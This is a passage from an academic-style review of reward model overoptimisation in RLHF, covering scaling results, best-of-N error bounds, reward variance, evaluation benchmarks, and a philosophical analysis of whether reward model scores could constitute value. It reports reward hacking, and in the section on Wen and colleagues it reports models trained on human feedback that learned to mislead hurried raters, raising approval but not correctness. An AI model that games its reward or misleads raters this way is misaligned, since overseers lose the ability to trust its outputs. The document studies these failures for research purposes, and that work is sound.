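*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the finding about policy size is based on only those two sizes. It also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more, ending with a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Later evidence agrees with Gao and colleagues about the size of the model that supplies the reward. In methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

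Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as independent draws from a bell curve of quality, and prove that no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence (d² in the notation above), M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also prove that a suitable method can get within a constant factor of this limit.

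Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit only slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the limit is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%. The formula also gives a stopping rule. With 600 comparisons, letting K exceed about 7 can't raise the limit, and further drift only gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the number of candidate answers, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M and 57% for one based on M. The diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact formula.

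The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't measure the effect of more comparisons per prompt. It selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a reward model (the "gold model") in place of human judges. The results measure how closely one network follows another, but they don't show how far the gold model differs from human judgement.

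### How a small average error permits a large loss

A developer might hope to rule out overoptimisation by making the reward model's average error very small. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this isn't enough. They define the error ε by

ε² = average of (score − true quality)² over answers from the original policy

They assume that scores and quality both lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and that the N candidates are independent draws from the original policy. For any small ε there are then cases in which best-of-N does worse than another available policy by at least roughly

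√N × ε

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The other policy isn't out of reach, since its good answers are not especially rare among those the original policy writes. The loss occurs because the selection goes wrong, and it grows as the developer considers more candidates.

Suppose that a policy's answers about a blood pressure of 150/95 have quality 0.8, except for one in 10,000, which tells the patient that the reading is ideal. That answer has quality 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The model scores all the other answers correctly, so its mean squared error is 1/10,000 and ε is only 0.01. If the policy writes one answer, the patient almost never sees the bad one. With 100 candidates, best-of-N returns the bad answer 1% of the time. With 10,000, it does so 63% of the time, and the average quality of the selected answer falls from 0.8 to about 0.3.

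A test set of 3,000 answers drawn from this policy would have a 74% chance of not including the bad answer, in which case the reward model would get a perfect score.

The example also shows where the square root comes from. An answer that appears once in N draws can be overrated by √N × ε and still add only ε² to the mean squared error. Best-of-N makes N draws, so it will probably find that answer. The theorem describes the worst case, and many reward models will do better. But a developer can't tell from a low average error on ordinary answers which case applies.

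Aouad and colleagues cite an even broader result from Joar Skalse and colleagues in 2022. Except in trivial cases, a proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls unless the two rank all policies in the same order. A reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons is very unlikely to match the true order exactly, so developers have to limit the optimisation or watch its results.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

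*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different failure, in which quality hardly improves. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between the scores of answers the policy generates, but accuracy measures only whether the scores are in the right order.

Suppose a policy gives the blunt and the reassuring answer about blood pressure equally often, and almost never gives a rude one. The blunt answer is the best of the three and the rude one the worst. Two reward models score them as follows:

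| Answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.51 | 1 |
| Reassuring | 0.49 | 0 |
| Rude | −1 | 0.5 |

Model X ranks every pair correctly, while Model Y wrongly scores the rude answer above the reassuring one. But the score gap between the two answers that the policy usually writes is 1 for Y and 0.02 for X, so training with Y initially pushes the policy towards the blunt answer 50 times as strongly. Most of X's score range separates those two answers from a lower-scoring one that the policy hardly ever gives.

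Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It is 0.25 for Y and 0.0001 for X. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

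They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. This proof treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and assumes exact, very small training steps. Real language models share their parameters between answers and learn from samples, so they also ran experiments.

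Five reward models learned from different mixtures of comparisons, some using answers written by the policy and others using answers from an existing dataset. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. A sixth model ranked everything exactly as ArmoRM did, but with smaller gaps between scores. All scores are on a common scale, and the table shows four of the six models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
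|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts paired with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of them | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None of them | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. There were only six reward models, and one was designed to be accurate but slow, which helps explain the negative correlation. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

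For the first couple of passes, one proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the proxies' advantage disappeared, and the true reward levelled off sooner or began to fall. A proxy that raises the true reward quickly can therefore be better for a short training run but worse for a long one.

High variance isn't enough either. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the same reward model had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model being trained. This may help explain why, in the tests of RewardBench 2, benchmark scores predicted performance well for best-of-16 selection but poorly for reinforcement learning. In selection,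 only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse a measure because it counts every departure from the true reward as harmful. Model Y's mistake about rude answers lowers its accuracy but does no harm as long as the policy avoids rudeness. The mistake would matter if training made rude answers more common.

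### Which tests predicted what people later preferred

According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), it was still an open question whether accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons predicts a policy's performance. The most direct test is to train language models with different reward models and ask people which results they prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* did this to validate a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

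PPE has 12 metrics. Seven use human votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). One of these measures accuracy on individual pairs, and others test whether the reward model ranks 20 language models in the same order as the voters, or how well its confidence matches the evidence. The other five use problems with checkable solutions, each with 32 answers from the same language model. They include how often the top-scoring answer is correct and how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers. The 12 domains are seven categories of human votes, such as mathematics and instruction following, and five benchmarks with checkable answers.

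To compare these metrics with the results of training, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer that each of nine reward models scored highest with another of the 16. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the higher-scored answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

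The best copy scored 1216 on the site's scale and the untrained Llama scored 1178, so people would prefer the trained version about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, although those differences were within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not always produce better copies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

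Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. Accuracy on problems with checkable answers predicted people's preferences less well than accuracy on human votes did, though mathematics was the most informative subject. The researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

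With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many combinations of metrics and domains, and some will have looked good by chance. The result is still valuable because real people judged the trained models.

The two experiments used scores differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that accuracy predicts little. In the PPE experiment, the scores only determined which answer counted as chosen, so the gaps between them had no effect on training. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the gaps determined how strongly each answer changed the policy. DPO also learned from answers collected before training began, which leaves less room for overoptimisation than reinforcement learning does. The researchers acknowledge that other training methods and language models might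 give different results.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) takes as established the distinction between a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test and the performance of the policy trained with it. The distinction also applies to reward models that reason in text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from work on such models that better reasoning does not necessarily make them more robust to overoptimisation.

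### When approval rises and correctness does not

In the experiments with gold models, overoptimisation eventually lowered the score that stood in for human approval, a drop that a developer could detect by asking people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where asking people would not reveal the problem, because the raters' approval went up.

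The researchers trained language models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. For the questions, they used two different reward models trained on human judgements. For the programs, they used a simple automatic test instead of a reward model. People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers determined correctness separately, using readers without a time limit for the questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

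Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The raters also made more mistakes after the models were trained in all three set-ups, and were more likely to accept a wrong answer. In one set-up they were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, where guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people or rewarded them specifically for doing so, but an answer that convinces a hurried reader earns the same reward as a correct one.

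These models were small by 2026 standards, and the raters worked under tight time limits, so the figures may not apply to current systems or to more careful checks. However, the limits allowed more than the minute or so that raters often spend on a judgement.

The result also matters for theories that connect value with people's responses. If a good answer were one that these raters approve of under these conditions, training would have made the answers better. That is plainly false for the correctness of a program, though it is more plausible for a property such as being reassuring. A defender of such a theory can reply that three minutes of reading is not an ideal condition for judging quality. But ideal conditions would then have to be good enough for judging answers that training has adapted to the raters, as well as the answers people saw before.

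### How well the remedies work

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. This works well if their errors are independent. If three reward models each independently overrate one in 10,000 answers, all three will overrate the same answer only once in a trillion. But if they all learned from the same raters that reassurance is good, even the lowest score will be higher for reassuring answers. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble is also less likely than a single model to give all of a policy's answers nearly the same score.

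Developers usually limit drift with a penalty for KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given drift but not the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training earlier. A well-chosen penalty can prevent the gold score from declining, but it doesn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

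Huang and colleagues propose a stricter limit, based on the chi-squared divergence. It changes the probability of each answer to

new probability = original probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the limit (it is unrelated to the β in the curves) and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now rises in proportion to its score, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially. In the blood pressure example, with β = 0.02, the chi-squared limit makes the bad answer 11 times as common, or about one in 900. A KL penalty with the same β would make it 22,000 times as common relative to the others, and the policy would give it 69% of the time. The same β doesn't mean the same strictness in the two methods, but the example illustrates how an exponential can magnify a rare error.

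Huang and colleagues prove that their method's guarantee does not weaken as the number of candidates grows. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N selection improved at first and then got worse, while their method stayed roughly level after its initial improvement. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown. Limiting drift reduces the damage from a poor reward model but does not correct the model's error. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method of choosing among a policy's answers has a loss that grows with this error.

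Fresh ratings deal with the cause more directly. Developers collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue from there. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the total drift d, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula of Gao and colleagues becomes

gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gain of 1.2, two give 2.6 and four give 4.0. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes repeated retraining as slowing overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

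Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained entirely on the policy's own answers were 66% accurate on such answers, compared with 59% for those trained on other answers. The models trained on the policy's own answers also had twice the reward variance, but they were less accurate on the older dataset. A developer who relied on a fixed benchmark might therefore have rejected the models that were better for training the policy.

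Fresh ratings can correct a reward model whose scores no longer match its raters' judgements, but if the raters approve of wrong answers, the next reward model will learn to favour those answers again. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest changing how people judge as well as collecting more of their judgements. Readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers that hurried readers missed, and a full set of tests caught faults in programs that people had approved. Such checks take more work per answer, and for questions about tone or comfort there may be no test to run.

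## Can a trained model be the judging subject?

Earlier tests compared a reward model with something outside it, such as raters' choices, checked facts or another network that stood in for people. A bolder idea is to make the model itself the judging subject, S. One answer about blood pressure would then be better than another because the model would score it higher.

Suppose the model scores the reassuring answer 1.2 and the blunt answer 0.4. On a constitutive reading, the higher score makes the reassuring answer better. On an evidential reading, the gap between the scores is evidence that about 69% of raters would choose the reassuring answer. On an ideal reading, the scores estimate what people would choose if they knew the facts and had time to think, and here the estimate is probably wrong.

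No published paper seems to use a reward model itself as S, perhaps partly because researchers rarely say what they take values to be. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The nearest published proposals treat an AI system as an adviser or critic, which fits the evidential or ideal reading better. Arguments for or against the constitutive reading therefore have to draw on arguments about other judges.

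### What a score could settle

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which moral words could apply to the parts of a reinforcement learning system. They divide these words into four main classes:

- deontic, such as "right" and "forbidden"
- evaluative, such as "good" and "better"
- fittingness, such as "justified", which applies to responses that get things right
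- reason-related, such as "a reason for"

An action can be right without being a fitting response, as when someone donates to a medical charity because most doctors have brown eyes. Rewards come in degrees, but rightness and fittingness don't, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward can represent goodness or a reason, but not rightness or fittingness.

One account of reward functions in general treats a positive reward as good, a negative one as bad and zero as neutral. A reward model trained on comparisons supports less than this, because only the gaps between its scores matter and zero has no special meaning. If such scores constituted value, they could make one answer better than another to the same prompt, but they couldn't make either good.

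Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single reward allows only one respect in which an action can be good. The blunt answer is good because it is accurate and bad because it may frighten someone, but the score combines the two. They add that morality needs its own reward function. In one of their examples, a system learned from demonstrations to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Its learned rewards penalised eating ghosts but also favoured eating dots, which is just how to win the game. They see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. Most reward models mix considerations in the same way, since raters' choices reflect accuracy, politeness and a preference for lists. A defender of the constitutive reading can therefore say at most that the scores determine which answer is better overall.

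### Scoring and valuing

One argument against even this modest claim starts from what a dispositional theory requires of S:

1. On a dispositional theory, things are valuable because S would value them.
2. Valuing something is a favourable attitude, which Lewis identifies with desiring to desire it.
3. Giving something a high score is not a favourable attitude towards it.
4. So a model that only gives scores can't be S in a dispositional theory.

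Lewis wrote about people, and the third premise applies his view to reward models. The premise is plausible because training teaches the model to predict choices, which doesn't require sharing the preferences behind them. For example, a shopkeeper can predict that her customers will love a perfume she can't stand.

A functionalist would reply that a state counts as valuing because of what it does, and that a machine's state could do the same thing. For example, *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes "basic value" as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Scores have a partly similar effect during training, since larger gaps between them usually change the policy more. Perhaps the reward model and the policy together value what scores highly.

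Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a more demanding functional test for saying that an AI system has an ethics of its own. The system must work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies, but it needn't be conscious. Lu contrasts Deep Blue with AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited fast search and rules that people had given it. AlphaGo found Go strategies that professionals then studied, and it became natural to say that it understood the game. Lu thinks that current systems trained on human feedback are like Deep Blue, because the feedback only changes which behaviour they learn to produce for reward.

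This is open to dispute for language models that can criticise a principle and apply it to new cases, but it is much more convincing for a reward model that outputs only a score. Such a model has no plans, can't revise anything once training stops, and has nothing like the conflict of a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't. A generative reward model comes closer because it reasons in text before grading, but in NVIDIA's version the developers supply the principles. The functional reply shows that a machine could value things, but it doesn't show that existing reward models do.

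The defender could drop dispositional theories and keep only the general schema, which allows R to be any response, including a high score. But the schema allows almost any definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the deliberately absurd example of defining wrong actions as those that would make J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, snicker early in the morning. Nobody has a reason to care about Hoover's snickers, so the defender has to explain why we have a reason to care about scores.

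Lewis's theory can explain why people care about value because his judging subject is "we". In *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (2006), López de Sa defends the principle that, necessarily, if something is good then we would desire it under suitably reflective conditions, leaving aside weakness of will. If a reward model were the judging subject, an answer could be good even though none of us would want it however long we reflected. Some philosophers, such as David Brink, deny that value has any necessary connection with motivation and wouldn't mind this result. But anyone drawn to Lewis's theory because it explains why people care about value would lose that explanation.

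### Models that fit equally well

Suppose the defender finds some reason to care about scores. There is still the question of which model's scores to use:

1. Two reward models can fit the same human comparisons equally well and rank new answers in opposite orders.
2. If fitting the comparisons gives one model's scores the power to constitute value, it gives the other's the same power.
3. The reassuring answer can't be both better and worse overall than the blunt one.
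4. So fitting the comparisons doesn't give a model's scores this power.

This resembles the problem of ideal observers who react differently, but applying it to reward models appears to be new. The two models that learned accuracy and reassurance respectively from the same 10,000 health comparisons illustrate the first premise. The "Love" and "Freedom" results suggest that the choice of base model can create such differences in practice, although those models may not have fitted their data equally well. If the comparisons leave ten independent yes-or-no questions open, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of answers fit the data.

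People also disagree, but a developer who dislikes one reward model's verdict can keep training others from different base models until one gives the verdict she wants. Doing so wouldn't make her favourite answer any better.

The defender could remove the contradiction by relativising value to a named model, so that the reassuring answer is better-for-model-A and worse-for-model-B. Philosophers have developed related views about human judges. For example, *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement* (Kölbel, 2020) treats judge-dependence as a generalisation of response-dependence.

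A hospital would still have to decide which model to use. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for someone who knows every truth about what is good and every truth about what is "good" in another community's sense, but still has to decide which to consult when acting. The hospital could likewise know how both models score every answer and not know which scores to follow. If it chooses the model that serves patients better, it is judging the models by a standard that comes from neither model.

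### When a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimisation supplies a more direct argument:

1. If scores constitute quality, an answer with a higher score is always a better answer.
2. Optimisation sometimes produces answers that score higher but are worse.
3. So scores don't constitute quality.

A defender of the constitutive reading has to reject the second premise and say that people are mistaken whenever they think optimisation has made the answers worse. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among the assumptions behind RLHF, that raising the reward corresponds to better behaviour. This common assumption can be false, and developers test it by asking people or checking the answers. The constitutive reading would make it true by definition, leaving developers nothing to test.

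Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example with the same consequence. In a 2016 paper, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman imagined an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 in one possible state, and killing three people earns 3 in the other. The agent can ask a companion which state it is in before acting. If the states are equally likely and every other choice earns nothing, asking first earns an average of 2, killing at once earns 1.5, and baking at once earns 0.5. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman call asking first sensible.

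Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if this reward function is the "true" ethical one, killing the three people is morally best in the second state. They suggest that the example may be a joke or represent only something the agent thinks possible, but they find the moral theory in it very odd. Most readers will conclude that the reward function is wrong, which they can do only if something else determines what is right.

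The defender's best reply is to limit C to familiar inputs. We don't judge a tomato's colour under a blue lamp, and perhaps we shouldn't use a reward model to score answers unlike those in its training data. A developer can specify this limit without evaluative terms, for example by counting an answer as familiar if the original policy gives answers of that kind at least 1% of the time. This would exclude many overoptimised answers, including the one in 10,000 that called a reading of 150/95 ideal.

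Limiting the model's authority to familiar inputs wouldn't exclude the reassuring answer, which is common and scores highly because raters like it. The limit addresses errors that arise when the policy moves away from the training data, but not mistakes the model learned from the raters. It also leaves the model with no authority over new kinds of answers, although developers train reward models partly to judge answers that nobody has rated. If the developer instead defines familiar inputs as those on which the model still agrees with people, then people have replaced the model as the judging subject S.

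### Choosing a model without assuming the answer

The defender might try to exclude all the bad reward models at once by saying that S is the model trained to judge correctly. This falls foul of the ban on "whatever it takes" conditions:

1. The description "the model trained to judge correctly" assumes that there are already facts about which judgements are correct.
2. If an account assumes these facts in choosing S, it can't show that S's responses create them.
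3. So this way of choosing the model doesn't support the constitutive reading.

López de Sa applies the ban to subjects as well as to conditions. Describing the subjects as "whichever subjects respond to a thing exactly when it is good" makes the "if and only if" statement true but uninformative. The same reasoning applies directly to reward models.

A hospital could avoid the circularity by freezing one version of the model and identifying S by its exact weights, perhaps several billion numbers, without referring to value. This description is rigid in López de Sa's sense, because it picks out the same judge in every imaginable situation. "The hospital's current reward model" is flexible, because it picks out a different judge after each retraining. If S is the current model, the hospital can make the reassuring answer better just by retraining the model to prefer it, but later training makes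 no difference if S is the version installed on 1 June.

López de Sa uses the television comedy *The Simpsons* to test which kind of description suits a property. He thinks that if our sense of humour changed so completely that the programme no longer amused us, it would no longer be funny. This suggests that what counts as "funny" changes with our sense of humour. He argues that "good" works in the same way, although he accepts that many people disagree.

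For a reward model, the flexible description gives the hospital too much power over what is good, and the rigid one prevents it from correcting mistakes. Suppose staff discover in July that the June version rewards false reassurance. If the June scores define what is good, any model that fixes the problem is worse at judging answers. The hospital also needs a reason for choosing the June version. If it chose that version because its scores agreed best with doctors and patients, it trusts the scores as evidence of what doctors and patients think.

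Another argument of Mark Johnston's, which López de Sa calls the Missing Explanation Argument, supports the same conclusion. If being funny consists in being disposed to amuse us, however our sense of humour may change, then a thing's being funny can't explain why we are disposed to be amused by it. Similarly, if a better answer is whatever the current model would score higher, its being better can't explain why the model is disposed to score it higher. López de Sa accepts this result for human values. With a reward model, though, we know roughly what explains the disposition. Raters chose certain answers and training adjusted the weights to predict their choices, so it is hard to see why the prediction should have more authority than the choices.

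### Would people and a reward model disagree?

When a doctor thinks the blunt answer is better and the model scores the reassuring one higher, it seems that one of them must be wrong. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment helps test this. On Twin Earth, the seas contain a different liquid, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman, 2014) explains that a visitor from Earth who learned this would stop insisting that the inhabitants' "water" is H₂O, because the two communities use the word for different things.

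Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral version. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to judge actions and decide what to do. But our use of these words follows the consequences of actions, while theirs follows duties, because they feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. If the words meant whatever governs their use, visitors would again find that there was nothing to argue about. Most people think the argument would continue, and each side would think the other mistaken about morality.

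*Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (Holland 2001) extends this argument to theories like Lewis's. If "good" means "what we are disposed to value", each community can be right about its own dispositions, so the communities don't disagree. The argument also counts against defining value relative to a named reward model. The doctor's judgement would be correct about what is better-for-doctors and the model's output about what is better-for-the-model, but the doctor wouldn't accept that this settled the matter.

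It is less clear that she disagrees *with the model*. Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, point out that we see a real disagreement on Moral Twin Earth partly because the two communities use moral words for similar purposes. If the other community called an action "right" only when it involved vigorous exercise, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness. A model that outputs only scores is even further from us, because it doesn't use moral words, make decisions or treat anything as important. When the doctor rejects its score, she is doing something more like rejecting a reading from a faulty blood pressure cuff, which doesn't involve disagreeing with the cuff. An LLM judge that gives reasons and answers objections is a harder case, because its words play more of the role that ours do.

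Elliott and Isserow also argue that people can disagree even if they mean different things by their words, because disagreement depends on their attitudes. If so, Lewis can answer Holland, since people who value different things have conflicting attitudes. This doesn't help the constitutive reading, because if a score-only model has no attitudes, any real conflict is between the doctor and the people who chose to use the model.

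Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, thinks Holland's argument works only against theories that define moral value directly by responses. A theory could instead define more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, by responses and then build morality out of them. This approach suits the blood pressure case quite well. If patients on another planet found blunt warnings soothing, they wouldn't be disagreeing with anxious patients here. Patients' responses could determine whether an answer is distressing, and a separate moral theory could determine how much the distress matters. But these would be the patients' responses, which the reward model can only predict.

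### Scores as evidence of human responses

De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism is about people and other animals, but it offers a good model for this reading. In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal the agent learns from and what the agent is supposed to maximise. De Font-Reaulx separates these two roles. He thinks our reward signals are evidence of basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence of an object's distance. We can therefore discount a misleading signal, as we do with an optical illusion. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

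The alternative is that the signal itself is the goal. This fits the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be understood as maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. De Font-Reaulx objects that if the signal were the goal, the best life would be one spent pressing a button that produces it.

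"Constitutive" has a narrower meaning in this debate than in a theory of value. A score can constitute the target of a training algorithm without making anything good, just as a school can target exam marks without making marks the same thing as education. De Font-Reaulx states explicitly that basic value is a psychological quantity. In his example, Kurt pursues holiness, and this pursuit can explain everything he does even if nothing in the world is holy.

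The evidential reading makes it clear what would show a reward model wrong. If its scores imply that 69% of raters will pick the reassuring answer and only 40% do, the model has made a mistake. When raters reject answers that were given high scores after optimisation, their judgement is evidence against those scores. The usual training algorithm can't discount a misleading score, because the score is all it receives. Developers have to correct for misleading scores by limiting how far the policy drifts or collecting new ratings.

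According to De Font-Reaulx, an agent learning from such evidence also needs a signal that is right on average, given the situation, and a simple enough learning task for its estimates to approach the true values. They don't if the signal is systematically misleading, as sweetness would be for someone trying to eat healthily. Averaging more signals reduces random errors but not a consistent one. A finished reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring an answer 100 times yields no more evidence than scoring it once. Better evidence has to come from new ratings or from models with different errors.

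Even an accurate prediction of raters' choices can mislead a developer about what people want for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about this. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, and judge each step by everything they expect to follow from it. A reward function that best fits their choices then satisfies

learned reward of s − learned reward of s′ = long-run value of s − long-run value of s′

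for any two situations s and s′ that a chain of such comparisons connects. The theorem implies that the learned reward treats a useful step as an end in itself.

Sitting in a doctor's waiting room, for example, is worth nothing in itself. Suppose it leads to treatment worth 10 points with a probability of 0.8, while staying at home leads to the same treatment with a probability of 0.2. The long-run values are 8 and 2, so the learned reward for the waiting room is 6 points higher. A system that added up this reward at every step could score highly by keeping the patient in the waiting room and never letting her see the doctor. The raters' preference for going to the doctor was sensible, but the developer mistakenly treated it as evidence of the waiting room's immediate reward rather than its long-run value.

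### Scores as estimates of an ideal judgement

Raters can also be wrong, and a model that predicts their judgements perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Several authors have hoped that AI could correct such mistakes and come closer to an ideal judge. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software modelled on Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and would gather facts that people have no time to find. Someone who cares about animals could ask it for a restaurant that avoids meat from factory farms. If she couldn't state her principles, it would ask her about various cases and work out rules from her answers.

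Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact. Software can't have all that information, so Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's principles determine which facts are relevant. The software's advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant". We can show such advice is wrong by finding that the restaurant buys factory-farmed meat, against the user's principles, or that the software has those principles wrong. The advice isn't meant to settle which principles are correct.

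*Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) similarly suggests using an AI system as an additional, dispassionate check on our moral judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) starts from the premise that ignorance, confusion and bias distort human moral judgement. It proposes building human morality into AI in several steps, with the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case.

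Hume thought that the standard of taste comes from "true critics", who have wide experience, make fine distinctions and are free from prejudice. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, proposes that language models may fit this description better than any person, since they have read more and have no personal attachments. It concedes that they don't feel anything and calls them a mirror of human judgement rather than its source. The claim that they are impartial because they lack a self is doubtful, since reward models can inherit leanings from their base models, and some LLM judges favour answers that refuse on ethical grounds far more than users do.

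To test any of these proposals, researchers need judgements made under better conditions than usual. Ordinary ratings aren't enough, because

observed preference = ideal preference + effect of the rater's actual conditions

Suppose 69% of ordinary raters choose the reassuring answer, which gives it a lead of 0.8 points. Fully informed people might choose it just as often, in which case ignorance has no effect. Or they might prefer the blunt answer by 1 point, in which case ignorance shifts ratings 1.8 points toward the reassuring one. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so collecting more ratings of the same kind won't show which is right.

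*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) runs into this difficulty when it assumes that each comparison has an ideal set of qualities to consider, such as accuracy and politeness, and an ideal weight for each. The weights depend on the context, so accuracy counts for much more than politeness when someone asks a factual question. This is reasonable, but if the weights can be different for every comparison, a rater can choose the more accurate answer or the more comforting one, and some set of weights will justify either choice. We can infer the ideal weights from raters' choices only if we also assume something about how weights carry over from one comparison to the next.

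Researchers can make progress by varying the conditions of judgement, for example by telling a random half of the raters the usual threshold for high blood pressure. Suppose the share choosing the reassuring answer falls to 45% in that group, and to 30% in another group also told about the risk of stroke. The reassuring answer's lead would then go from 0.8 points to −0.2 and then to −0.85. A reward model trained on many such experiments could learn to predict how informed people would judge answers that only uninformed people have rated. Researchers could check its predictions by informing more people and asking them to judge those answers.

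This would improve on ordinary ratings and is probably the most useful form the ideal reading can take, but it is limited to the best conditions researchers can create. Nobody can give a rater all the facts, or make her imagine every consequence as vividly as Firth required, so any claim about what she would choose under those conditions is an extrapolation from a trend. Some facts may also change what she cares about, as the first kiss did in Sobel's example. If well-informed raters still disagree about how much comfort is worth, the model can predict the disagreement accurately, but someone has to decide whose judgement it should estimate.

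## Ways of specifying whose judgement counts

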